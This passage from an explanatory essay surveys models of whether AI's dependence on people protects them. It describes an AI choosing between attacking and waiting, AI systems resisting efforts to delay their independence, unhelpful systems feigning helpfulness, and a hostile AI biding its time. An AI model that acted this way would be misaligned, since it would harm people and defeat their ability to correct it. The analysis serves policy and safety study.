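The share that keeps people working must also be below 1 − θ. With h at one third, an AI that could produce 60 percent of its output alone would give up as much as 40 percent of the resources, which could leave people no poorer than before AI. If it could produce 70 percent alone, it would give up at most 30 percent. People might still accept, since a breakdown could be worse, but they would be poorer than before AI. The AI's overall capability doesn't affect this condition, because it multiplies what the AI can produce with people and without them equally.

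People might also get a better deal by threatening to do damage. Let g be the output the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of the most it could produce. The condition for people to gain then becomes

h < 1 − θ + g

Mohseni counts both dependence and the ability to do damage as leverage, though threatening to damage an AI is different from threatening to withhold work. Damage worth 100 units is half the output of an AI that produces 200, but only 1 percent of the output of an AI that produces 10,000. As the AI's output grows, g shrinks toward zero unless people's ability to do damage grows as fast.

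Meeting the condition makes a deal that is good for people possible but doesn't guarantee it. Each side will accept anything better than a breakdown, in which people could lose much of what they had before AI. An AI that is more patient or acts faster can push people into a deal only slightly better than that. In the paper's main illustration, the AI becomes more capable, more independent and a stronger bargainer at the same time, while a breakdown becomes more harmful to people. People become worse off than before AI once the AI can produce about a third of its output alone, even though a deal that is good for them remains possible until it can produce two thirds.

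Mohseni also finds that dependence doesn't help suppliers who compete with one another. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other, like the unorganized technicians in the earlier example, until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. The gains go only to those who control a chokepoint, such as a coalition of all the suppliers or a company that owns the chips.

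In one calculation, the 5 percent of the population who control the AI's essential input stay above their pre-AI level until the AI could produce 92 percent of its output alone, even if it cares nothing for people. When the AI could produce only half its output alone, everyone else already needs it to give human well-being a weight of at least 0.81 for them to stay above their pre-AI level. A weight of 0 means that the AI cares only about its own goal, and 1 means that it cares only about people. The size of the gap between the two groups comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the rest of the population bargains less effectively and would lose more in a conflict.

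Once the AI needs nobody and people can't hurt it, they stay above their old level only if it cares about them. If it also has all the bargaining power, the weight it must give to human well-being is

κ/(κ + m)

where κ (kappa) is the AI's capability, meaning what it can produce for its own goal with one unit of resources, and m is how fast people's well-being rises with extra resources at the break-even share. With s at 3, m is about 1.1. An AI with a capability of 10 must then give human well-being a weight of 0.90, and one with a capability of 1,000 must give it 0.999.

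This result assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that more capability makes each unit of resources more valuable to it without limit. Mohseni tested more than 16,000 combinations of settings. When the value of the AI's goals grew with its capability, 42 percent of the combinations required nearly perfect alignment, and when it didn't, none did. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show how much of the pessimism comes from this assumption.

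Mohseni also assumes, without proving it, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. If new tasks for people kept appearing, it might always need them. An AI that no longer needed people might also leave them alone if it didn't want anything they had. A precedent from biology is less comforting. Most complex cells contain mitochondria, which supply them with energy, but the single-celled *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the job it had needed the mitochondrion for.

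Most of the model's results treat humanity as a single bargaining party. People who never organized could count only on the share that keeps them working, which the AI would provide out of self-interest, as a farmer feeds cattle. The main model also measures well-being, not control, so a future in which people lived comfortably but could never correct the AI would count as a success. In an extension, Mohseni assumes that people value the ability to correct the AI, and finds that they then need the AI to care about them somewhat, even if its goals are limited.

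### Rewarding AI systems that help people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) begins with the writer Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. Lo and Zhao test this idea by modeling natural selection among AI systems. Some systems spread faster than others because they attract more of the money and attention needed to make new copies. The systems don't have to plan, bargain or fear anything for this to happen.

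In the model, AI systems belong to families that share the same software. Each copy either uses some of its resources to help people or uses all of them to make more copies, so helpful copies usually multiply more slowly. Occasionally a shock, such as a flaw in the shared software, hits every copy in a family at once, and people decide which ones to restore.

Suppose helping uses 10 percent of a copy's resources, and after a shock people restore every helpful copy and no others. Two shocks occur over 100 generations, each of which is a cycle of training and deployment. A family with no helpful copies dies out at the first shock. A family in which a fifth of the copies help ends up about 170 times as large as one in which they all do, because it gives up far fewer resources in the 98 normal generations. Selection therefore favors some help, which works like insurance against shocks.

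If people give AI systems nothing except restoration after shocks, and favor helpful copies when they do, the fraction of helpful copies that selection favors is

f = z/c − (1 − z)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

The letter z is the chance of a shock in each generation, and c is the share of its resources that a copy uses to help. The letter s now measures people's accuracy: they restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The letter a is the family's ability to restore its own copies, as a fraction of people's ability. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The table shows f when shocks hit 2 percent of generations and helping takes 10 percent of a copy's resources.

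| People's accuracy | AI cannot restore itself | AI has a tenth of people's ability | AI has a fifth of people's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent | Under 1 percent |
| 95 percent | 15 percent | 4 percent | None |
| 90 percent | 8 percent | None | None |
| 80 percent | None | None | None |

If people restore helpful and unhelpful copies equally often, selection favors copies that don't help at all, even if the AI can't recover from a single shock without people. Helping may keep human society healthy and so better able to repair machines, but families of unhelpful machines benefit from those repairs just as much. Butler's argument therefore lacks a step, because dependence favors kindness only when people treat kind machines better than others.

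Regular rewards can achieve more than rescue after a disaster. If people are 90 percent accurate and helping takes 10 percent of a copy's normal resources, a reward worth 12.5 percent of those resources is enough for selection to favor families in which every copy helps. Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of settings and found enough help to sustain the human population in only 2.4 percent of them. When they added a reward worth 20 percent, the figure rose to 36.4 percent. They chose the ranges for illustration, so neither number is a forecast.

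Punishment is less dependable. In one example, people limit the copying of AI systems that they judge unhelpful but misjudge 10 percent of them. Genuinely helpful systems spread fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a system's new copies. If the penalty is weaker, unhelpful systems still spread fastest, and if it is stronger, systems that spend resources on appearing helpful spread fastest.

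Selection can also destroy the conditions that favored helping people. A family of AI systems can put resources into repairing itself, and once self-repair protects it with fewer resources than helping people does, the fraction of helpful copies drops straight to zero. Growth in the number of copies has a similar effect, because more copies share the same human repairers. People may also free ride by leaving others to check which systems deserve rewards.

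Lo and Zhao find that complete dependence offers some protection. If the AI systems can't restore themselves, and people can restore fewer of them as the human population shrinks, the AI systems can't drive that population to zero. As people become scarcer, each shock cuts the number of AI systems more deeply, and the harm they do shrinks too. This result supports the optimists' narrowest claim without assuming that the AI systems are deterred or plan ahead. But it doesn't rule out repeated declines in the human population.

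Once AI systems can partly restore themselves, human survival may depend on luck. In one simulated history, five early shocks held the AI systems back while people multiplied and became better able to reward help. In another with the same starting point, only one early shock occurred, the AI population grew too fast, and the human population declined toward zero. People came out ahead in 52 percent of 1,000 such histories.

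These outcomes unfold over human generations, and in the model AI behavior usually adjusts at once to whatever selection favors. In three simulations with gradual adjustment, it typically took between 12 and 45 human generations. That would be far too slow if AI systems could do without people within decades. The lesson about rewards applies sooner, because developers decide every year which AI systems to keep and copy. At present they mostly keep the ones that make money, which only partly overlaps with helping people. The model also includes only behavior, not goals, so a hostile AI that was waiting for its chance would count as helpful.

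### Keeping AI dependent on purpose

People could try to prolong AI's dependence. In the preprint *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to maintain themselves, such as self-repair and the ability to find and process raw materials. Until AI systems have these, Yamakawa suggests, people could bargain with their physical abilities. In return, AI systems might offer knowledge that improves people's lives enough that they welcome the arrangement, and delaying the 21 technologies would prolong it.

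Yamakawa also warns that AI systems might force people to work for them, and that systems that wanted to survive might resist the delay, which could turn a temporary conflict into a lasting one. The preprint's estimates of how hard each technology would be come from chatbots, and one of the five trials reversed the pattern of the others. Yamakawa says not to put much trust in these ratings, but the argument about bargaining doesn't rely on them.

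Mohseni accepts that dependence can give people more time and benefit both sides for a while, but shows that people can lose out even while an AI needs them. Lo and Zhao add that needing people doesn't by itself make AI systems helpful. Yamakawa's arrangement would therefore require people to bargain together or consistently reward good behavior, and having more time doesn't make them do either.

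The worry about conflict also arises when the AI simply chooses between attacking and waiting. If people extended its wait from 5 years to 20, the minimum chance of success at which it would attack would fall from 53 percent to 11 percent. Delay could still make people safer if it kept the AI's chance of success below 11 percent, or if people offered the AI something worth having in the meantime.

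Competition would make it hard to keep AI dependent on human labor. A data center operator that replaces technicians with robots saves on wages and may recover from failures sooner. The operator keeps these savings but shares with everyone else the risk of making AI more independent. Countries have a similar incentive. If two countries started with economies of the same size, and one grew by 30 percent a year with full automation while the other kept people in essential jobs and grew by 25 percent, the first economy would be 48 percent larger after ten years. Few governments would accept falling that far behind a military rival.

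A narrower rule would slow growth less. Suppose a country automated nearly everything but reserved a few steps for people, such as starting up power plants, and lost half a percentage point of annual growth. Its rival's economy would be about 4 percent larger after ten years, which a worried government might tolerate. But whoever performed or controlled the reserved steps would hold a chokepoint, and everyone else would depend on how they used it.

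If robots could already start up the power plants and only a law stopped them, the AI would not be materially dependent on people. It could use the robots as soon as it was willing to break the law. It would be materially dependent only if the robots, or the factories that make them, did not exist. An AI would then need years to build them, and people would have a good chance of noticing. This kind of dependence protects people best, but it also puts them at the greatest competitive disadvantage, because they would have to give up most of what those machines could produce.

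An international limit could reduce that pressure, and inspectors could check it by counting robots and chip factories. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labor, chips and power that AI needs still requires people, and binding AI to future terms while people can still halt its development, because an AI with more bargaining power would insist on better terms for itself. Agreements between countries would also be easier to reach early, because a government that already has millions of capable robots would have to scrap them or leave them idle, while one that hasn't built them yet would only have to change its plans.
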